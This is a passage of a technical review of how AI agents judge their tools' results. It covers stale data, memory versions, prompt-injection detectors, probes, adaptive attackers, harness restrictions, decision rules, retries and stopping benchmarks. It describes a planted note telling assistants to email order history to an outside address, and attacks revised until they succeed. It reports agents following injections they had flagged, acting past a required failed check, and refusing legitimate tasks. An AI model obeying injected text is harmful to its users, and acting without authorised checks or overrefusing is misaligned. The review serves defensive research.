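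| All news | 100% | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

When a model makes a decision, it also writes watch conditions, which are short descriptions of events that would spoil the plan. These worked about as well as the full background for Claude and better for Ministral, because they brought in fewer irrelevant items. The result in the first row follows from the test's design, since a model that receives no news keeps every choice and half of the choices should change.

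Claude's errors came mostly from not receiving the news, but Qwen and Ministral often misread the news they did receive. When the researchers delivered only decisive news, all three models made every decision correctly. When the researchers also delivered related news that should have made no difference, Qwen and Ministral abandoned all 16 decisions for which a disruption would be over before the planned activity began, while Claude kept all 16.

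A program can do some of this checking. In another test with 75 decisions, a rule removed news about disruptions that would start after the activity had ended. Qwen's accuracy rose from 85.3% to 92.0%, though the difference could be due to chance. The news in all of these tests is synthetic, so the results don't show how often later news overturns real decisions.

If a single lookup would reveal the change, refetching just before acting is simpler than keeping a ledger. This still leaves a short gap before the action, which sometimes matters. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) examines agents that operate a computer from screenshots, and counts a step as stale if the screen changes significantly between the screenshot and the agent's action. For a purchase, the shop's system can close the gap by comparing the price the agent expects with the current one and refusing the order if they differ.

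### Outdated entries in an agent's memory

Agents that save facts for later sessions can end up with several versions of the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team an athlete played for. The memory stored every version, and each question was about the current one. On the 468 facts used for testing, a standard search by similarity of meaning ranked an outdated version first 53.0% of the time. In the athlete example, every version names the same person, so ranking by similarity doesn't favor the latest one.

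Murshed then gave the top five search results to two models, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6, and asked them the same questions. Each pair of accuracy figures in the table lists Qwen's first.

| How the memory handles old versions | Current version ranked first | Accuracy without dates | Accuracy with dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps them and ranks by similarity | 46.4% | 55.8% and 61.1% | 95.9% and 95.7% |
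| Keeps them and puts the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% and 67.7% | 95.7% and 94.4% |
| Keeps them, finds the right person and ranks by date | 98.9% | 32.7% and 68.4% | 98.3% and 95.7% |
| Replaces them with the newest version | 98.9% | 98.3% and 97.9% | 98.3% and 97.2% |

The last two methods put the same statement first for every question, so the difference between them comes from the older versions further down. Without dates, those versions cut Qwen's accuracy from 98.3% to 32.7%. Ranking the newest version first can even give lower accuracy than ranking by similarity. In the second row, Qwen's accuracy was well below that of the similarity ranking, but it rose well above it when Murshed reversed the order of the results, so Qwen may treat the last statement as the newest.

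Showing the year of each statement removed nearly all of the problem. This remedy is easy to apply, but the test conditions favoured it because every year was correct and the newest statement was always the true one. A memory containing old news reported late would be harder to handle.

Replacing old versions avoids the need for dates, but the memory system has to detect when two statements are about the same fact. A method that matched exact names put the current version first 97.2% of the time when every statement used the person's full name, but only 16.9% when later statements used a short form, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard. Replacing old versions also deletes the history, which some users need. The memory system Graphiti instead keeps old entries and marks them as outdated, but its default search doesn't use the marks. In a test on 150 facts, putting the valid entries first raised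 Qwen's accuracy from 59.3% to 89.3%.

A model may give an outdated answer even when told which statement is newer. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. For each of 74 questions, the model saw four statements, one of which was the current answer. Both models answered every question correctly when the other three statements were unrelated. Replacing one of the unrelated statements with the outdated answer lowered accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and every error was the outdated answer.

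These results may differ from StaleBench's because the newer statements here were invented and often contradicted what the models had learned in training. One named Thomas Kyd as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, while the older statement correctly named Pierre Beaumarchais. As Poikarayil and colleagues point out, the models may therefore have been favoring familiar answers rather than older ones. Real updates can have the same problem, because a model's training data often contain the old value. Until someone tests this with unfamiliar names, it is safer to keep outdated entries out of the context when the model needs only the current value, and to show dates when it needs the history.

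## Screening a result for injected instructions

In the shop example, an up-to-date list of all 340 orders would still include the delivery note with an instruction for AI assistants to email the order history to an outside address. The easiest defence to add is a detector, a program that checks each tool result before it reaches the model and estimates whether it contains injected instructions. A builder can add one without changing the model or the tools.

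The harness passes the result's text to the detector, which returns a score, usually between 0 and 1. A score above a threshold flags the result, and the harness then either drops it or stops the task and asks a person what to do. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) counts a task as blocked if the detector flags any of its harmless results, since the agent then can't finish the user's work.

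A lower detection threshold catches more attacks but blocks more ordinary work. In one of Liu's tests, PIGuard, an open detector released in 2025, caught 73.1% of injected results at its default threshold of 0.5 and flagged 20.0% of harmless ones. With the threshold raised to flag only 1% of harmless results, it caught 2.1% of injected ones. No threshold works well for a detector that gives some harmless results its highest scores, as PIGuard did when it gave 1.00 to a message confirming a password change.

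The detector should read all the text that the model will receive. Many small detectors accept only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so the harness has to split a longer result, score each part and use the highest score. Otherwise, the detector won't read an injection near the end. Splitting also raises the chance of a false alarm, because each extra part could trigger one.

### Fifteen detectors on agents' tool results

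Builders often choose a detector by its score on a public benchmark such as BIPIA, which plants attacks in emails, tables and programming answers. Liu tested whether these scores predict how well a detector performs on the tool results that agents read. The study covered fifteen detectors and two judges. The judges are general language models that see the user's request as well as the result.

To measure false alarms, Liu needed tool results known to be harmless. AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated banking, office, chat and travel applications, includes the correct tool calls for each task. Liu ran these calls without a language model and with no attacks in the data, which produced 339 harmless results from 97 tasks. Liu then planted the benchmark's attacks in the data, repeated the calls and labelled a result as injected if it differed from the clean version.

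An earlier attempt at labelling searched each result for the attack text. AgentDojo reformats long text, so the search missed one kind of attack and labelled every result containing it harmless. A detector that correctly flagged those results would have seemed to raise false alarms.

Liu also replayed the calls from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, after adding attacks from another source to a field that an outside seller could write to. The table shows some of the results. The columns on harmless results and blocked tasks use each detector's default threshold. The columns on attacks use the threshold that flags 1% of the harmless results in that test.

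| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
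| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as judge | not reported | not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | not reported | not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A builder who relied on BIPIA would choose PIGuard, which missed nearly every AgentDojo attack. Liu compared the benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. For detection, tau was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks.

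The detectors' ranking by false-alarm rate was more consistent, with a tau of 0.67 between AgentDojo and τ-bench. But false-alarm rates on ordinary prose poorly predicted those on tool results. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, compared with 30.1% of harmless AgentDojo results. A builder can easily measure false alarms by replaying the agent's own harmless calls, but needs injected examples in the same format to measure detection.

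The AgentDojo detection rates are less precise than the sample of 585 harmless results suggests. The sample used to set the 1% threshold appears to be 195 results counted once for each of three kinds of attack, so one or two high-scoring results determine the threshold. The 95% interval for the Llama judge's detection rate runs from 26.6% to 75.2%. Liu also set each threshold on the same harmless results used in the test, which favours the detectors.

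### What the training data explain

Liu argues that a detector works on text whose form resembles its training examples. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including complete emails, tables and programming answers. Liu's main test used only the half of BIPIA's attacks that did not appear in that data. Including the other half would have raised detection only from 95.1% to 97.9%. Both halves come from the same generator and appear in the same kinds of document, so the unseen attacks were not very different from the ones in the training data.

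PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu used on τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the tool results with these attacks and 55.8% of those with the nine that weren't in its training data. Training on the wording of an attack apparently didn't help PIGuard detect the same attack in a tool result.

Horizon-Labs led on both agent benchmarks, although Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in its training data. Its developers had trained it on other attacks planted in documents and tool results. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, similarly found that classifiers designed for chat safety transferred poorly to attacks embedded in an agent's surroundings.

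The form of the training data probably doesn't explain everything. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent data, yet it caught only 20.1% of AgentDojo attacks. Prompt Guard 2 did fairly well on both agent benchmarks, although its documentation mentions no such training. Only two of the developers published enough data for Liu to audit, and the audit could detect only exact copies.

### Language models as judges

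A judge can compare a tool result with the user's request, which most small classifiers aren't given. Liu asked two models whether the result tried to make the assistant do something the user hadn't requested, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The models caught 54% to 78% of attacks on the agent benchmarks, a smaller share than Horizon-Labs caught. The Qwen judge caught only 1% of the BIPIA attacks meant to change how the agent answered the user's own question. Liu's prompt asked mainly about unwanted actions, so a differently worded prompt might catch more of these attacks.

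These were small models. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested larger ones on web pages, without showing them the user's request. Its benchmark pairs 38,675 pages containing an injection with clean copies of the same pages. Most of the injections come from real websites. On pages in HTML, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97% of the injections but also flagged 14.3% of the clean pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 caught about 80% and flagged 4.0%.

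The researchers also trained a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, which caught about 98% of injections and wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages. Screening 1,000 pages cost about $0.18, compared with at least $18.95 for the frontier models. But its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages, as with PIGuard and BIPIA, so it may do worse on other pages. On the same benchmark, its false-alarm rate rose to 7.40% when it read the pages as Markdown, a simpler text format that many agents use, so builders should test a detector on the format their agent reads.

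The benchmark may also make detection look easier than it is, because it leaves out attacks that all of its screening systems miss. A real page was included only if a browser agent's classifier or keyword rules flagged it and at least four of six votes from three frontier models confirmed an injection.

A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen and colleagues gave fifteen models pages containing injections twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of cases where a model followed an injection, it had flagged the same page in the classification test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, while GPT-5.5 did so on 2.0%. The grading counted any movement towards the injected instruction as following it, so many of these attacks may not have achieved their goal. Still, the result is a good reason to run the check as a separate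 call and have the harness act on the verdict, instead of asking the agent to watch for attacks while it works.

### When attacks are rare

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one result in 1,000 contains an injection, and the detector catches 82.2% of injections, as Horizon-Labs did on AgentDojo, with a 1% false-alarm rate. Out of 100,000 results, 100 contain an injection, and the detector flags about 82 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless results. Only 82 of the 1,081 flagged results, or about 7.6%, are real attacks.

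In general, if p is the share of results that contain an injection, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are real = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f).

Raising the detection rate d to 100% increases the share of flagged results that contain injections only to 9.1%, whereas reducing the false-alarm rate f to 0.1% increases it to 45%. Measuring such a low false-alarm rate requires testing many harmless results. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 from AgentDojo at its default threshold, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 0.9% would also flag none of them about one time in twenty.

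The attack rate depends on which sources the agent reads. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known attack phrases and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. At that rate, the same detector would raise about 1,500 false alarms for every real attack it caught. The true rate is higher because the search could find only known phrases. The rate an agent encounters may also differ because it doesn't visit pages at random.

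Injections are much more common where the writer gains by influencing the reader. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, found hidden injections in about 1% of nearly 200,000 real resumes. At that rate, about 45% of the detector's flags would mark real injections if it worked as well on resumes as on AgentDojo. The detector is unlikely to work that well on resumes, because more than 90% of the hidden injections contained no instructions, only material such as extra skills.

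Searches of real web pages have produced many false matches. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 12,075 (43%) of the 27,860 matches in their web crawl. Harmless matches can come from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. When Google searched the public web for known attack patterns, it used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches, according to SecurityWeek. Chen and colleagues had models vote on about 1.09 million distinct pages that a classifier or keyword rules had picked out, and only 5.3% received enough votes to count as injections. The models may have missed some real attacks, but most of the other pages were probably harmless.

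False alarms also add up over a task. If each harmless result has an independent chance f of a false alarm, the chance of at least one among n results is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a detector that stops the task on any alarm would stop about 9.6% of harmless tasks with ten results and about 39% of those with 50. To stop only 1% of harmless ten-result tasks, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per result.

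In practice, false alarms aren't independent. A detector that flags a tool's standard confirmation message will flag it every time, so false alarms will make some tasks fail on every attempt and never affect others. Retrying the failing tasks won't help, but the builder can find the problem before release by replaying harmless tool calls.

### A fast filter followed by a slower check

False alarms do less harm if a flag triggers a second check instead of blocking the task. A fast filter reads every result and sends suspicious ones to a slower check, such as a language-model judge. The filter can be a text classifier or a linear probe, which calculates a score from the internal activations of the agent's model. A probe adds little computation because the model already produces these activations when it reads the result. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*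 (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports that Anthropic uses such probes in many of its products.

Probes can score well in tests without learning to recognise injections. In the usual AgentDojo test, the harmless cases come from different points in the conversation than the injected ones. Kale and Vishwanath fitted a simple formula that used only position in the conversation and text length. It ranked a random injected case above a random harmless one 91% to 98% of the time, almost as often as the probes did.

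They then compared each attack with the same point in a clean run, and with harmless text in the same format as the attack. At the default threshold, standard probes wrongly flagged 80% of the clean points and 98% of the harmless lookalikes (medians over six models). Adding such cases to the training data and using a different classifier reduced these rates to 17% and 11%. Tests with the new classifier alone showed that most of the improvement came from the data. Liu's AgentDojo detection rates may have a milder version of the same problem, because the harmless results came from different tool calls than the injected ones.

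If 1% of a million tool results were attacks, the standard probe would send about 315,000 results to the second check and the retrained probe about 74,000. At one second per check, this would take 88 hours with the standard probe and 21 with the retrained one. The estimate assumes that the second check catches every attack it receives, but no judge in Liu's or Chen and colleagues' tests did so.

The retrained probes were less reliable in applications they had not seen in training. They still raised few false alarms there, but at the default threshold they caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probe. Kale and Vishwanath also tested a text classifier trained on the same data. It caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent when they set its threshold using the new application's normal traffic, but only 38% with a threshold from the old applications.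 A builder who moves a filter to a new product should therefore set its threshold again.

### Attackers who revise their text

Injected instructions found on real websites rarely work as written. In tests by Khodayari and colleagues, models that summarised pages containing them complied at most 8% of the time. The rate was highest for small models that received plain text, and it dropped to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the text kept the page's structure.

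An attacker can keep revising injected text until it works, so tests with fixed attacks overstate protection. Chen and colleagues simulated this on 1,024 tasks with a program that ran each attack against an agent, revised the text based on the agent's behaviour, and tried again, up to 64 times. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the agent. With revision, at least one attempt succeeded on 30.7% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% for GPT-5.5, and 78.8% to 95.4% for the other five agents.

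A repeat of the test on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite used the BrowseSafe-Guard detector to screen each page. If the detector flagged a page, the agent received a notice in its place and continued with its task.

| | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection succeeded | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| At least one success in 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| At least one success in 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
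| Tasks completed with no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the original injected pages, but an attacker with 64 attempts still succeeded on most tasks. In 848 of the 862 successes, the final page passed the detector. The detector did raise the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0, counting each failed attack as 64 attempts.

This test is demanding because the program knew the exact page and task, while a real attacker usually has to guess what the user will ask. However, an attacker can practise on their own copy of a publicly available agent. Liu didn't test attackers who adapt to the detectors and therefore treats the study's detection rates as upper bounds.

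An attack may have succeeded even if the agent completed the user's task. The screened agent completed the task in 182 of the 194 successful attacks on it that changed data or settings.

### Limiting what outside text can cause

A harness can also restrict what outside text can make the agent do, whether or not a detector recognises the text as an attack. A tool policy lets the agent make only the calls a task needs. Provenance tracking records where each value came from and applies rules when the agent uses it. For example, the shop's harness could refuse to email any address that came from a delivery note, however the note was worded. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that this approach works even for companies that can't retrain the model or see inside it.

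Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instruction Override*, compared several of these designs with other defences on 90 simulated workplace tasks. In each task, an outsider, such as a customer in a dispute, tried to change part of the work the user had requested, for instance by inflating a refund. The figures are averages over five models.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed with no attack |
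|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Repeats the user's request after each result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| Detects and removes injected text (DRIFT's isolator) | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| Restricts tool calls (Progent) | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| Tracks the source of values (CaMeL) | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Restricting tool calls hardly reduced successful attacks, because the agent needed the refund tool anyway and only the amount was wrong. In one analysis of two models, Progent blocked 8 of 116 harmful calls. Restrictions should work better against an attack that needs an unrelated tool, such as the planted request to email the order history.

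CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks but also kept the agent from doing most of its work, so some attacks may have failed only because the agent did so little. Many of the tasks needed values from tool results, and the rules probably rejected some legitimate values. For example, if a user asks the agent to send an invoice to the address in a customer's last message, a rule that marks customers' messages as untrusted will keep the invoice from being sent. Zhang and colleagues wrote the rules for these tasks, so other rules might allow more work.

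Detection and removal gave the best balance in this test, but it protected better against planted goals than against planted false claims. With it, the success rate of attacks that gave the agent a different goal fell from 15.0% to 2.4%. The rate for attacks that made a false claim about current facts fell only from 18.6% to 12.1%, because such claims look like ordinary data.

Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether a source has the authority to settle the question. If the user says that the order record determines the refund, the harness can reject an amount from the buyer. This doesn't work when someone outside the system is the proper source. A buyer who gives a false reason for a return may be the only person the agent can ask, and only independent evidence would expose the lie. A result can pass every screen for instructions and still be false, like the planted search answers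 that agents often accepted.

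## Choosing what to do with a result that passes or fails

A check can miss a fault or flag a good result, so a pass or fail doesn't determine what to do next. The agent or its harness has six main options.

| Response | When it suits | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Use the result | No check found a fault, or the fault doesn't matter for this use | An error would cost far more than a delay |
| Repeat the call | The fault is brief, such as a locked database | The fault affects every call, or the call pays, sends or books something |
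| Consult another source | The fault persists, such as an ignored filter | Both sources draw on the same faulty data |
| Use it with a caveat | The agent can describe the gap, such as "the latest 20 of 340 orders" | A program will act on the value without reading the caveat |
| Withhold it | Nothing can repair the result and an error would be costly | Good results often fail the check |
| Ask the user | The request is ambiguous, sources conflict, or the action needs approval | The user can't know the answer |

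When a result contains injected content, the harness may need to withhold only part of the result. In the shop example, it can remove the delivery note and still pass on all 340 amounts.

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recommends a response based on what the agent lacks. If a required input is missing, the agent should ask for exactly that input. If it can't confirm a fact, it should run one limited check, then either continue or hand the task to a person and explain what it tried. If the next step would make a commitment that the user hasn't approved, it should state the consequences and ask for approval. The limit on checking is sensible because an agent that keeps querying may get a result that passes but answers a different question, as happened in Dip and colleagues' tests.

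### A rule for using a result

Let p be the probability that a result is bad, given everything the agent knows about it. Using a bad result costs A. Refusing a good one costs R, for instance because an employee has to look up the figure by hand. The expected cost is pA for using the result and (1 − p)R for refusing it. Using it is cheaper if pA < (1 − p)R, which rearranges to

p < R / (A + R).

If A is 20 and R is 1, the limit is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If an error does 1,000 times as much harm as a refusal, the limit falls to about 0.1%. A builder who can't put a number on A or R can estimate A/R by asking how many good results they would give up to stop one bad one.

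A caveat works by lowering A, the harm from an error. If telling the user about a gap cuts A from 20 to 4, the limit rises to 20%. A caveat that the user ignores doesn't lower A.

Asking also carries a loss, because it interrupts the user. If that loss is 0.3 and the user always answers correctly, asking has a lower expected loss than either using or refusing the result whenever p is between 1.5% and 70%. If the loss from asking is more than about 0.95, asking is never the best option.

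### What a check is worth

Suppose 5% of a tool's results are bad, and a check flags 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones. With A = 20 and R = 1, the average losses per result are as follows.

| Policy | Cost of using bad results | Cost of refusing good results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use everything | 0.05 × 20 = 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Use only results that pass | 0.05 × 0.20 × 20 = 0.20 | 0.95 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 | 0.25 |

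Without the check, refusing every result gives the lowest expected loss, because 5% is just above the limit. The check reduces the expected loss by 0.70 per result, so it is worth running if the loss from running it, including any delay, is less than that.

The check helps because it separates results whose chance of being bad is below the 4.8% limit from those above it. A result that passes has a 1.1% chance of being bad, and a flagged one has a 46% chance. Most flags are still false alarms, as with rare injections, but refusing flagged results is right because 46% is far above the limit.

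The check can improve the agent's decision only if between about 0.3% and about 19% of results are bad. Below that range, the agent should use even flagged results, and above it, the agent should refuse even those that pass.

A builder who misjudges how many results are bad can therefore do worse with a check than without one. If 25% of results are actually bad, using every result that passes leads to an average loss of 1.04 per result, while refusing every result leads to a loss of 0.75. Builders often don't know what share of results are bad, and experiments that plant faults can't measure it.

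A second check can also help less than expected. Suppose it has the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first, and the harness refuses a result if either check flags it. If their errors are independent, the two checks together catch 96% of bad results and flag 9.75% of good ones, and the expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.13.

But checks often miss the same faults. When rows are missing, for example, neither recomputing the total nor asking a verifier catches the problem. If the second check catches only 10% of the bad results that the first one missed, and the false alarms are still independent, the loss rises to 0.27, and the builder would be better off with one check. For two checks to do as well as one, the second has to catch about 23% of what the first one misses. A builder can measure this share by running both checks on the same set of bad results.

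### Repeating an action that may have worked

If the agent sends a refund request and the connection times out, the payment system may already have issued the refund, so repeating the call could pay the customer twice.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) proposes that the harness verify a call's outcome before retrying it. After an ambiguous response, the harness waits briefly and queries the system to see whether the intended change has happened. If it has, the harness reports success; if not, it repeats the call. If the query is inconclusive, it waits and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

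Every attempt carries the same idempotency key, an identifier that lets a server recognise a repeated request and apply it only once. This prevents a duplicate refund when a system shows updates late and the query misses a refund that has already gone through. The query should also check every part of the outcome, since an invoice may exist but lack its amount.

The researchers tested the method with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. They injected timeouts, late updates, partial changes and conflicts at three levels. At the highest level, the chance of a timeout was 35%. Each figure in the table comes from 25 runs.

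| Task and fault level | Duplicates, plain retry | Duplicates, verify first | Success, plain retry | Success, verify first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Activate a customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Activate a customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record an invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Record an invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
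| Record an invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Duplicates fell in every row, although the drops for the customer task at the low and medium levels could be due to chance. The success rate is a poor guide to safety here. At the high level, plain retry succeeded in 64% of customer runs and created duplicates in 72%, so at least 36% of runs succeeded and also created duplicates.

The comparison probably overstates the method's advantage, because the plain-retry prompt included instructions to retry without checking and to leave out the idempotency key. The verification queries were also written by hand for these two tasks, and a builder would have to write new ones for each kind of action.

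In a separate test on the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues tried a version that verified the outcome but never retried. It succeeded in about 80% of runs, compared with 72% for the full method and 58% for plain retry. It created duplicates in 20% of runs, compared with 28% for the full method and 42% for plain retry. The difference between verifying alone and the full method may be chance, but the benefit seems to come mainly from verifying. For an irreversible action, verifying once and then reporting any problem to a person looks like a reasonable default.

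### Accepting or questioning the output of code

Some models often reject good results. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied maths models that write and run Python programs while they reason. In 40% to 60% of the problems the models got wrong, their reasoning contradicted a program's output, and in over half of these conflicts they followed the reasoning. One model reasoned its way to 18, got the correct answer of 17 from its program, and still answered 18.

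The proposed remedy, adaptive tool trust calibration (ATTC), relies on the model's confidence in the code it wrote. At each token of the code, the harness takes the highest probability that the model assigned to any token. It then computes the geometric mean of these n probabilities:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If C is at least 0.96, the harness inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning with an instruction to believe the result. Otherwise, it inserts an instruction to consider improving the code or changing the reasoning.

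ATTC raised eight models' average accuracy on five maths benchmarks by 4.1 to 7.5 points. About two thirds of the largest gain came from the two smallest benchmarks, which have only 30 and 40 problems. Accuracy was similar for thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98. It dropped when the threshold was so low that the model always trusted its programs, so the benefit doesn't come simply from trusting the tool more.

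The average can hide a doubtful step in a long program. If nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.5, C is 0.92 and the model reconsiders. If 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.5, C is 0.98 and the model accepts the result, even though the 0.5 token may be the one that matters.

A more basic limit is that ATTC never examines the tool's output. It suits a working interpreter, where the most likely fault is in the model's own code. With the corrupted code tool in Yang and colleagues' tests, a correct program that the model wrote with high confidence would return a wrong number, and the harness would prompt the model to trust it. ATTC also requires access to token probabilities, and Xu and colleagues haven't tested it with search.

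### Whether agents stop when they should

Agents also have to recognise for themselves when to stop. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 17 models with 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. Each pair consists of a task on which the agent should act and a version with a single change that means it should refuse or ask. For instance, a tool it needs always fails, or the calendar shows a different meeting time from the one the user gave.

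The agent passes a task where it should stop only if it takes no critical action and tells the user about the problem. A second model judges the reply. The main score, paired accuracy, is the share of pairs in which the agent passes both tasks, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. Models passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should stop. Average paired accuracy was about 56% for failed tools. It was lowest of the eight categories for conflicting evidence, at about 28%, and no model scored above 40% there.

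In the three categories where the reason to stop appears in a tool result, 74% of failures happened after the agent had received that result. Liu and colleagues conclude that agents mostly fail to act on what they know. That may overstate the case, because receiving evidence isn't the same as noticing it. In one task, location records placed a user at two points about 7 km apart within ten minutes. No model commented on the distance as a problem, and some relied on a verification tool that checked only the times. (Someone in a car could cover that distance, so it's also debatable whether the agent should have stopped.)

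In another task, the agent was supposed to cancel a trip only if a verification tool confirmed the traveller, but the tool always returned an error. GPT-5 tried it four times and refused to cancel, while GPT-5.5 tried it five times and cancelled anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 never called the tool. It checked the account record instead and cancelled, but checking another source isn't enough when the task requires a particular check.

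The researchers then reran the benchmark on three models with a strict instruction to verify each request and to refuse or ask if anything failed.

| Model | Instruction | Passed when it should act | Passed when it should stop | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strict | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% |
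| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strict | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strict | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% |

The instruction helped the two models that acted too readily but made Opus 4.7 refuse many legitimate tasks. Paired accuracy weights wrong actions and needless refusals equally, but the instruction could still be worthwhile for Opus 4.7 if these errors are weighted by the harm they do. If the agent should stop in 5% of tasks, the instruction is worthwhile once a wrong action does more than about 27 times as much harm as a needless refusal. This figure is rough because it counts every failure to stop as a wrong action, including some cases where the agent did nothing harmful but didn't explain why it had stopped.

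The scores are uncertain by about 5.5 points either way, and most come from a single run per task. The researchers wrote the strict instruction with the benchmark's categories in mind, so it may help less elsewhere.

A harness can enforce some of these stops instead. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian compared the two approaches on 144 simulated scenarios in staff records and server management. The agent should stop in 120 scenarios and proceed in the other 24. When instructed to pause if something was missing, GPT-4o stopped in 83% of the hazardous scenarios, up from 53%, but completed only 4% of the safe ones, down from 79%.

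In the enforced version, code ran before each tool call to look for missing fields and confirm the system's state, and a separate model judged whether the user had approved the action. GPT-4o then stopped in 90% of the hazardous scenarios and completed 92% of the safe ones. Across seven models, the stop rate ranged from 87.5% to 91% and the completion rate from 75% to 92%.

Llama 3.1 8B completed fewer safe scenarios with enforcement than with no safeguard (75% against 92%). There were only 24 safe scenarios, so each one changes the completion rate by about 4 percentage points. Only 24 of the hazardous scenarios involved a fact the agent couldn't confirm, so the study is better evidence about missing inputs and approvals than about suspect tool results.

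## Building the test cases for a trust evaluation

Published scores can't tell a builder whether a particular agent trusts the right results from its own tools. Testing this takes matched pairs, each consisting of a good tool result and a faulty version that differs in one property. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the tools on ordinary requests and save each full result, along with the text the model received. Confirm against the source that the result is complete, current and free of injected content.
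2. Copy the result and introduce one fault.
3. Keep the good version as the control. Give the agent each version in a separate run, with the same request and prompt.
4. Before any run, write down which responses count as right for each version.

Suppose the agent has to total a customer's orders. A good pair of test cases returns the same 20 rows both times. In the control, the customer has 20 orders and a separate counting tool returns 20. In the faulty version, the customer has 340 orders and the counting tool returns 340. The agent can then respond differently only if it asks for the count. If the control instead returned all 340 orders, the lists would also differ in length, and an agent that distrusts every short list would appear to have good judgment.

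For injected content, the control can contain a harmless note of about the same length as the planted one. *Trust No Tool* (2026) describes a set of this kind, with 7,012 malicious and safe variants of 1,753 existing tasks before curation. Each malicious variant has a safe control with a similar task and wording that restores a safeguard missing from the malicious variant, such as a review step.

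Testers should decide what counts as a right response before they read the agent's answers, so that they don't adjust the grading to fit them. In Li and colleagues' tests, when a bad filter value produced an empty result, one agent answered "0 people found" but warned that this didn't mean there were no engineers. A tester could count that as a wrong answer or as an adequate warning. The definition of success should also be strict. Sehgal and colleagues had to replace a scorer that counted any passing mention of the culprit as a correct diagnosis.

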